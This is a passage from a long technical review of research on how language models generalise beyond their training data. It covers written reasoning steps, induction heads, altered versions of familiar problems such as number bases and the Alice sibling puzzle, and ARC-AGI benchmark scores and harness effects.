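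*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar test on a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B. The test used strings of six symbols and five operations: reversing, substituting, duplicating, removing duplicates and rotating. Some versions of the model learned to write out each step, and others learned to answer directly.

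| Training problems | Steps written? | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 operations | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| 3 operations | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 and 5 operations | Yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |

They also removed one operation from all training problems except those with a single operation. The model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-operation problems, depending on which operation they had removed.

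Qwen3-4B had probably seen code that reverses and rotates strings, so its success is less certain evidence of generalisation than a from-scratch experiment would provide. But it does show that DataAlchemy's collapse is not a general property of written reasoning. The two studies differ in model size, earlier training and variety of problems, and neither shows which of these matters most. Tests of commercial models on altered problems address the claim about large models more directly.

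### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave small models a richer task and found one kind of generalisation without the other. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. Each model first trained on random walks over all the maps, including the test maps, to learn which points are neighbours. It then trained on shortest routes on one map of 2,000 points. Given a start and a goal, it had to write the moves (north, south, east or west) with no reasoning beforehand.

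The model found the shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps for which its training data included no shortest routes, provided the routes were no longer than those in training. These maps shared no points with the training map, so the model could not have combined memorised routes. Its accuracy fell sharply on longer routes, even on the training map.

The model might fail on longer routes simply because they give it more chances to make a mistake. To check this, the researchers cut each long route into two parts of familiar length and tested the parts separately.

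| | Routes of 21 to 30 moves | Routes of 31 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts solved separately | 85% | 80% |
| Whole route solved | 77% | 53% |
| Whole route solved, when both parts were | 81% | 59% |

The parts became only slightly harder, but the model became much worse at producing them in one go. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability. Unfamiliar positions in the text are an unlikely cause, since the random walks in the first stage were longer than any route in the second. The answer format may contribute, because the model writes only directions and has to work out where it is from the starting point and every move so far. Longer routes give it more moves to track.

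Because the researchers controlled the whole process, they could change one part at a time. The choice of data mattered most. With the same small number of training examples, the model reached 94% accuracy on new maps if every example was a different question, and 82% if it saw fewer questions with up to 32 solutions each. The share of the map's points included in the training data limited how accurate the model could be. Training on more than about four different goals per starting point added little.

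None of this solved the problem with longer routes. To reach 30 moves, the researchers had to add routes of 32 or 34 moves to the training data. These made up only about 1% of the data and raised accuracy to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made the model worse. The successful fix needs little extra data, but it brings routes of 30 moves within the training range.

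Reinforcement learning never outperformed the best model trained on worked examples, either on new maps or on longer routes. It did prevent the decline that occurred when ordinary training repeated the same examples too often. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that rewards on easy examples can teach a model a method for harder ones. Their proof does not conflict with this result, because their model could write down the points it passed. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised accuracy at every length, but accuracy fell just as steeply as the routes got longer.

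### Writing down the position after each move

*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which a player has to cross a grid to a treasure without stepping into a lake. The researchers varied what the model writes before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained model that accepts text and images, on 1,000 maps ranging from 3×3 to 6×6 squares. They controlled these maps but not what the model had learned in pretraining.

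The reasoning could describe each choice in words, list the coordinates of the player, treasure and lakes after each move, or both. Another format listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that records which squares it has visited and which it could try next. In both tests below, the treasure was further away than in any training map. For the second test, the researchers also placed the training maps inside 10×10 grids, so that only the distance was new.

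| What the model wrote before its answer | Maps of 7×7 to 10×10 | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 0% |
| Description | 9% | 0% |
| Coordinates | 75% | 36% |
| Coordinates and description | 83% | 55% |
| Steps of A* | 74% | 62% |
| Coordinates and description, trained on all shortest solutions | 91% | 85% |

Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that the model uses the coordinates to track its progress and the description to help choose its next move. That fits the difficulty a model had in the shortest-path study, where it had nowhere to record its position. Training on several solutions per map helped here, which appears to conflict with Tong and colleagues' findings. However, these extra solutions were added to the same 1,000 maps, whereas those in the shortest-path study replaced other questions.

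The advantage of mixing formats may be specific to this model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three Qwen3.5 models, all three did better with A* traces than with the mixed format, both on larger maps and in tests of distance alone. Fine-tuning on the mixed format even reduced the 2-billion-parameter model's success rate on larger maps with distant treasures from 78% to 50%.

### When familiar steps make a correct chain

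Liang and colleagues also offer a theory of why writing out steps can work on problems the model has never seen whole. They assume that training includes examples of every kind of step, though not of the complete problem. The text before each step must contain everything needed to carry it out, and the same network must carry out all the steps. Under these conditions, errors on the whole problem are limited by errors on the separate steps:

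$$R_{\text{whole}} \le \frac{B\,k}{\ln 2}\,(R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T)$$

Here T is the number of steps and k is the number of tokens in each step. R is the average loss per token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, capped at B. A chain can go wrong only if some step goes wrong first, so the chance that the chain fails is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step.

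Limited training data adds to the error, and that part grows with √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of examples for each step. If n stays fixed, quadrupling the number of steps only doubles this part of the error, because the examples from every step train the same network. The researchers also constructed a case in which the error does grow at this rate, so no better general guarantee is possible for this training method.

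The bound is loose in practice. Since the loss can't exceed B, the formula is informative only if the sum in brackets is below ln 2/k. For ten steps of 20 tokens, the model would need to give the correct token a probability of about 99.7% on average. The theory also keeps the context at a fixed length by dropping the oldest tokens. An ordinary transformer's context grows with every step, so the fiftieth step may look unlike anything in training even if the operation is familiar. A version of the bound for such mismatches adds a penalty at each step but gives no way to calculate its size.

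An experiment supports the assumption about what the text must contain. When the researchers removed the running list of remaining operations and the current string from each written step, average accuracy on seven-operation problems fell from 85% to 68%.

### Induction heads

Carrying a result from one step to the next requires copying, and transformers have a known mechanism for it. If a text contains "K Q Z" and later "K Q", two attention heads can together predict Z. In an early layer, the first head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of Z carries the information "preceded by Q". In a later layer, the second head, called an induction head, attends from the final Q to the position with that record and raises the probability of Z as the next token. The method depends only on two tokens being the same, so it works for combinations of symbols and sequences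 the model has never seen.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained small transformers on random sequences that contained a repeated stretch of 10 to 19 tokens, then tested them on sequences with repeated stretches of 25 tokens and different token frequencies. A two-layer model at first learned only which tokens were common. After about 2,000 training steps it abruptly learned to copy, and it succeeded on the new sequences too. A one-layer model never learned more than which tokens were common, since it cannot feed one attention head's result into another.

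The two-layer model learned the general copying rule only when its training data were varied enough. When the repeated stretches came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the model had not learned the rule after 20,000 training steps, and with small pools it memorised the stretches instead. DataAlchemy's three training pairs look very narrow by comparison, although the tasks are too different for the same threshold to apply to both.

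Large models also rely on induction heads. Song and colleagues switched off 50 of them in each of several models with about 7 to 11 billion parameters. Accuracy barely changed on questions with ordinary names and categories, but dropped when arbitrary symbols replaced these words. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, Llama 3 70B scored 89% when it wrote out its steps. Its score fell to 51% with 250 induction heads switched off, but only to 87% with 250 randomly chosen heads switched off.

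### Positions and step formats

Longer problems can require a model to handle positions it never saw in training, a difficulty separate from learning the rule. Attention alone ignores order, so most transformers receive extra information about each token's position. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) points out that a model that learns a separate vector for each of the first N positions cannot process an input longer than N. Even within that limit, the vector for position 60 is useless if no training example was that long. GPT-2 uses learned vectors of this kind, which may explain why DataAlchemy found that packing several examples into one text helped with new lengths but padding short strings to the full length did not. Packing would have placed the strings at many positions.

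One remedy is to start numbering positions from a random number in each training example, so that short examples also use large positions. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* and still found that models with ordinary written steps failed on longer problems. An induction head works well when "K Q" has occurred once before, but in a long text with a small vocabulary it finds many earlier matches. A model that needs a variable's current value has the same problem, because it must pick the latest of many entries.

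The researchers proved that, because of these obstacles, an idealised training procedure with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings is guaranteed to produce a model that works at lengths beyond those in its training only for problems in TC0, the class that a transformer can already handle in a single pass. The earlier theorems showed that written steps let a transformer represent solutions to harder problems, but training on short examples may not find a solution that also works on longer ones.

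Changing the format of the steps removes the obstacles. The first change gives every place in the problem its own label, or signpost, so that the model never has to choose between identical matches. The second records each change to a variable instead of its value. If the log for a variable that began at 0 reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", there is one more change to 1 than to 0, so the value is now 1. The model only has to count entries, which attention can do over a text of any length, instead of finding the last one. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with both format changes and an unlimited supply of labels, the same idealised procedure can learn to carry out any computation at greater lengths. A real model has a limited context, so a finite set of labels would be enough.

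They tested the formats on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on problems of up to 30 items. Recording changes let a model tell whether a string had an odd number of 1s for strings up to twice as long as those in training, where ordinary steps failed. On the puzzle of five rearranged objects, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved this further. Number labels also helped three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, given only five examples in the prompt.

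Another approach avoids long contexts. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model solves Sudoku puzzles in segments and carries only a summary from one segment to the next. The segments stay about as long as those in training, while the total reasoning grows by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as significantly simpler than true length generalisation. MAKER's million moves in the Tower of Hanoi also depended on keeping each call to the model short.

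### Which shifts transformers handle

Transformers generalise best when a familiar rule applies to new content, such as a new map or unfamiliar symbols to copy. The rule has to depend on relations between items, and the training data have to be varied enough that the model cannot succeed by memorising or using a shortcut. Models can also combine familiar steps in new ways if they have been trained on each step and write out the information needed for the next one. Longer sequences are harder because they change the positions and add both similar earlier entries and information to track. A model can handle sequences well beyond its training length when the format keeps each step similar to those in training. Otherwise, it usually needs some training examples near the new length.

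Covering many operations seems to help in ordinary mathematics too. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 problems involving gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many sets of arithmetic operations as possible. It rose only to 74% when the data contained many questions on fewer sets, and to 72% when the data contained fewer questions with ten solutions each.

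A problem's size does not always show how close it is to the training data. The grid-navigation model trained on A* traces solved 89% of randomly generated larger maps, but only 17% of those where the shortest route requires moving in all four directions. When the route had eight turns, it solved 1%. Such routes were rare in the small training maps. Adding 1,000 maps that required all four directions to the training data raised the 17% to 55%. It also improved accuracy on routes with many turns, which the new maps were not designed to address.

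## Large models on altered versions of familiar problems

Researchers outside the AI companies cannot control what a large model learns, though they can with a small transformer. They can instead take problems the model solves, change something that should not matter to anyone who understands the method, and see whether the model's score falls. They may change only surface details, such as names or numbers, or an assumption, such as the number base.

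Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call a problem with a changed assumption a counterfactual task. They treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an answer y under a set of assumptions w:

$$y = f_w(x)$$

In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9 it is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that in base 9 you carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned this procedure should do about equally well in both bases, while one that has memorised sums in base 10 should fail in base 9.

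### Number bases and chess openings

Wu and colleagues tested four models on 11 tasks of this kind. They also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that a model had understood the new assumption. The table shows results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when it wrote out its steps.

| Task | Usual version | Altered version | Easier check |
|---|---|---|---|
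| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10: 98% | Base 9: 39% | 90% |
| Predict what a Python program outputs | Lists numbered from 0: 74% | Lists numbered from 1: 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Normal board: 88% | Knights and bishops swapped: 54% | 100% |

GPT-4 judged openings on the altered chess board little better than guessing, which would score 50%, although it could identify where the pieces stood.

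These drops show that GPT-4 relied on the familiar form of the tasks, but not that it was only reciting memorised answers. Sums of two-digit numbers in base 9 have more than a hundred possible values, so guessing cannot explain a score of 39%. The score rose to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. GPT-4 also did better in more common bases, scoring 74% in base 16, which programmers use, but 57% in base 11, which is closer to base 10 but rarely used.

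A drop in accuracy also means less if the altered version is harder. For example, a musician asked to name the fifth note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. One result from Wu and colleagues avoids this problem. They asked models for the coordinates of objects on a map, then rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9%, but Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%. The rotated task therefore can't be much harder in itself, and GPT-4's failure probably reflects its own learned tendencies.

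Human baselines matter because people may also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could adapt to the new rules if they had enough time. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, most people answered correctly about the cooling coffee, but almost nobody did when stew replaced it. Such a drop therefore does not prove an inability to reason.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test into templates for generating new versions. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues point out that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled those variations well. They looked for a simpler problem that strong models would still get wrong.

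### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters each brother has. The answer is M + 1, because each brother has Alice as a sister as well as her M sisters. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

Nezhurina and colleagues used four versions of the problem with different small numbers and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. These two versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters are mentioned first, so the numbers may not be the only cause of the gap, but neither change makes the problem harder. Across all four versions, only three of the models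 from 2023 and early 2024 averaged more than 40% correct: GPT-4o (59%), Claude 3 Opus (51%) and GPT-4 (48%).

The same models did well on easier questions about the same family, such as "How many girls are there in total?", which also has the answer M + 1. They could therefore count Alice among the girls, but they often failed to include her when they had to count from her brother's point of view.

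The large swings between versions partly reflect how Nezhurina and colleagues sampled the answers. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0.1. This raises each probability to the power of 10 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model is choosing between a right and a wrong next token and gives the right one a probability of 0.6, the low temperature raises that to about 0.98, so a slight preference can look like near-certainty. They report that other settings produced the same main pattern.

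Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved nearly all the original versions. It did much worse on a new problem about two siblings, Alice and Bob, which asks how many brothers Alice has if she has three sisters and Bob has six brothers. The answer is seven, since Bob is also her brother. The researchers suspect that the original problem had contaminated the model's training data, because they had published it in May 2024. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original, its score on that problem rose from near zero to nearly perfect, but it still did badly on the new one. This shows that contamination could produce the pattern, but Anthropic would have had only about a month to pick up the problem before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

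To reduce this risk, Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on a version about friends. Alice has three male friends and six female friends, and everyone is friends with everyone else. The question is how many female friends one of the male friends has, and the answer is again seven. The table compares average scores on six variations with scores on MATH-500, the set of competition problems.

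| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

The first and last models were both built from Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and trained to imitate written reasoning, yet the first solved most of the friends problems and the last solved almost none. A gap this large suggests that the last model made a specific systematic error, such as always leaving out Alice, and not that models of this size cannot do the inference.

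The strongest models in the study were much steadier. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the friends problem and two harder ones, and their scores fluctuated only weakly. On one of the harder problems, about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview still ranged from below 60% to above 80% when a single number changed. o3-mini, the newest OpenAI model in the study, dates from January 2025.

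Corrêa and colleagues later compared models on planning tasks. When the names in the tasks were replaced with random ones, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. In planning, at least, newer models depended much less on familiar wording.

### Harder cases, combined skills and new approaches

A sibling problem with new numbers needs the same solution as before. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, changed what the solution requires. They wrote 40 templates for generating mathematics problems, with answers calculated by a program, and separated three ways in which a test can differ from training. These are examples of each:

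| What changes | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder case (exploratory) | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Combined skills (compositional) | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; find the real roots of a cubic | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| New approach (transformative) | Count the five-letter words that use letters from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies each of a, b and c |

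The training problem about words can be solved by considering each possible number of c's separately. In the test problem, it is much quicker to count every n-letter word and remove the impossible ones. There are 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat one letter n times use more copies of a letter than are available. The answer is therefore 3ⁿ − 3, or 240 when n = 5.

Sun and colleagues first tested four reasoning models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) on increasingly hard cases. All four did very well on the easiest levels and fell to near zero on the hardest. On one problem about distributing letters among containers, even 32 attempts produced no correct answer at the sixth level, though a program can solve the paper's example of the problem by tracking only 36 situations.

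DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests why. Finding the rank of a matrix takes a long but routine calculation. In R1's wrong answers to these problems, the share of text devoted to calculating fell from about 65% at the first level to under 40% at the seventh. R1 guessed more, even though the calculations it did write became more accurate. Apple's researchers saw a similar decline in effort on large puzzles. At the easiest level across the tests, about 38% of R1's wrong responses had contained the right answer before the model abandoned it.

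### What reinforcement learning improved

The researchers then applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,000 problems for each experiment. To test it on harder problems, they trained it on the first two levels and tested it on the third. Dziri (2025), in a summary also titled *OMEGA*, reports average gains of 38 percentage points on the familiar levels and 19 on the harder one. The gains were 61 and 53 points in logic puzzles, but 31 and 8 in geometry.

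The model did not improve at every level. On highest common factors, it scored 3% at level 5 both before and after training on levels 1 to 4. It may have had little to build on because it started with so few successes at level 5.

Training on two separate skills barely helped with problems that combined them. Accuracy on a single skill often rose above 69%, but most combined scores improved by 6 points or less. If a model applied each skill correctly 69% of the time and the combined problems required nothing else, it would solve about 48% of them (0.69²). Low scores are less surprising for pairs that include a skill the model never learned well, such as pattern matching, where training raised accuracy only from 6% to 22%.

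Some of the combined problems also require more than the two skills. In the table's example, the polynomials factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that compared the real roots of the two polynomials would find no match and wrongly conclude that they had no common factor. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. Liang and colleagues' string puzzles could be solved that way, which made them manageable for Qwen3-4B.

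On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. In one category it rose by 10 points, but the model still used the familiar method and succeeded only where that method happened to work. In another category, on matrix rank, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 70% to 40%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning struggles to produce new ways of reasoning. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they rewarded the model only on problems where the usual method works, which did not encourage other methods. Training on one method made the model worse at using another it could already use. The study used models with 7 billion parameters and does not show what larger models learn from more varied problems.

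### Training on basic forms of inference

Another approach is to train a model on inference with as little subject matter as possible and test whether the benefit carries over. *Beyond ’Aha!’* (2026) uses puzzles for three basic forms of inference. Deduction derives what must follow from given rules, induction finds a rule from examples, and abduction works back from an outcome to a possible explanation. One induction puzzle asks for the next number in the sequence 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. The sequence repeats four steps (double, subtract 4, double, add 3), so the answer is 106.

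The method trains a separate model on each form of inference, merges the models and then applies reinforcement learning in a particular subject. Together, the three stages raised performance by more than 10% over ordinary instruction-trained models. After reinforcement learning, the merged models also reached a higher ceiling in mathematics, coding and science than they would have without the puzzles. But merging makes it hard to tell which form helped.

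Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the forms separate in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*. They had two larger models write solutions to adapted versions of the puzzles, and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to imitate these solutions. They then tested both trained models on five sets of questions in ordinary language, including detective stories and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

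Deduction training gave the best results when a larger Llama model wrote the solutions, raising the average score from 55.4% to 58.7% for Llama and from 68.4% to 70.1% for Qwen. The largest gain on any one test came from abduction training with solutions from a larger Qwen model, which raised Llama's score on choosing plausible explanations by 14.6 points, from 48.6% to 63.2%. Llama averaged 59.2% in that run, so deduction is not always the best choice.

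The gains also depended heavily on the training method. When trained on the larger Llama's solutions, 12 of the 16 versions of Qwen did worse on average than the model had before this training. In the four that improved, the researchers had added extra feed-forward networks and trained only those, which may have protected what the model already knew.

It is also doubtful that better deduction caused the improvement. The larger Llama model solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles, and Cao and colleagues did not remove its wrong solutions from the training data. After training on the larger model's solutions, the best version of Qwen solved 72% of the deduction puzzles, down from 80%, even though its average on the ordinary-language questions rose. It may have learned to set out its reasoning more carefully, which helped with those questions but not with the puzzles.

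## Working out unknown rules during a task

In the ARC-AGI tests, the model has to work out the rules from a few examples or from the effects of its own actions, whereas problems about unfamiliar number bases or Alice's siblings include all the information needed to solve them. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

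A chess program that has played millions of games may beat a person who has played a few thousand, but this shows only that the program has more skill. Chollet's definition also takes account of what a system started with and how much practice it had. Without its weighting terms, his formula has roughly this form, averaged over many tasks:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

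Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond both. Chollet defined all three through the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly, so the tests are a practical substitute. They require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, and they give the test-taker very little to learn from.

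### A puzzle and a game

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. For example, suppose the first grid of one pair contains an empty rectangle, three red dots and one green dot, and the rectangle is red in the second grid. The rule could be to fill the rectangle with red, or to fill it with the most common colour among the dots. In another pair, most of the dots are green and the rectangle turns green, which rules out always filling it with red. If most dots in the new grid are yellow, the rectangle should be yellow.

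People usually solve these puzzles without training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a yearly contest based on the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people had solved.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses games instead. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 numbers, each standing for one of 16 colours, and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player isn't told which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to work that out.

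The score depends on how many actions a system takes. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the scoring weights each level by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a system that matches the baseline on the first level and then gets stuck earns 1/21, or about 5%.

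The baseline is more demanding than it sounds, because it excludes everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from logs of human play that the average tester scored 48%.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

ARC Prize tests commercial models on "semi-private" puzzles and games that it does not publish. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, and their scores on a separate private set determine the winners.

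| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| December 2025 | Best contest entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
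| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

The ARC-AGI-1 figures come from a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). With 172 times as much computation, o3 reached 87.5%. Most of the 2026 figures are in ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists three models at 97% or more on the games in November: GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

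A high score on the puzzles did not guarantee a high score on the games. GPT-5.6 had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. As late as November 2026, the smaller model Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on the puzzles and 2.6% on the games. In the games, a player has to choose informative actions and remember what they revealed, instead of getting all the evidence at once as in a puzzle.

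Offline systems improved quickly too. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, the contest's long-standing target, on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. The team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

### How a system learns a game

Suppose an agent starts a maze game and finds that the first action moves a small orange square up. It guesses that the square is the player. It tries a few more actions, sees the square stop at grey cells, and records that grey cells are walls. When the square touches a red shape, the level restarts, so the agent notes that red shapes are dangerous.

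The agent can then write a short program that takes a position and an action and returns the next position. It checks the program against the moves it has already made and corrects any rule that gives the wrong result. It then searches for a route by running the program. It can try a thousand routes this way without using any actions in the game, so a system that explores little can still play efficiently.

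*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open system that works similarly. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit on contest hardware. In the games, each agent tests its ideas with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so it can still use them when the conversation outgrows the model's context. For the puzzles, several agents separately write programs that transform the grids, and another agent reviews and revises their answers.

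The system scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, using four graphics processors for twelve hours, and 75.6% on the one for ARC-AGI-3, using one processor for nine hours. Nothing about the test games entered the model's weights, so the system kept whatever it learned about a game in its context and files. Frieder found no single component that explained the result.

Other systems differ mainly in how strictly they check their rules. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the agent has to state a prediction with every batch of actions, so each batch tests a prediction. Retrodict, a system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can act on a new rule only if the rule reproduces everything that has happened in the game so far. Zeng and colleagues separate finding the objects in a grid from finding the rules that move them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*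 argues that seeing the objects is the harder part and limits scores more than planning does.

GPT-6 Astra builds a model of a game even when it can only write notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes some of the shorthand it invented. In a game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

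In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. On tu93, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then wrote others to handle combat and patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened.

A system can also learn during a test by changing its weights. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles but not the test answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

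However a system learns one game, the benefit may not carry over to the next. *Continual-ARC* (2026) compared agents that kept their memory of earlier tasks with the same agents after their memory was wiped, to measure whether the memory saved effort. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, one method cut spending on tasks the agent had already met by 37% for the puzzles and 13% for the games. It saved nothing on new tasks of either kind. These are early results for a few methods, but they suggest that the agent stored solutions rather than better ways of finding them.

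### What the harness contributes

The same model can score very differently depending on its harness, the software around it. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. These are some of Astra's results, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
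|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Later models also do better with an adapter. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

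OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

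ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for every company to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It now publishes both kinds of score. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and believes a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

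The Provider Adapter seems the better basis for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking one move ago without having to write it down. The standard harness also tests whether a model can identify which of its conclusions it will need later.

However, the harness doesn't account for all of the progress. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% two months later. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra achieved with its reasoning preserved. With reasoning preserved for both, Sol reached 38.3% on the public games and Astra reached 99.9% on the semi-private ones, which had been harder for Sol.

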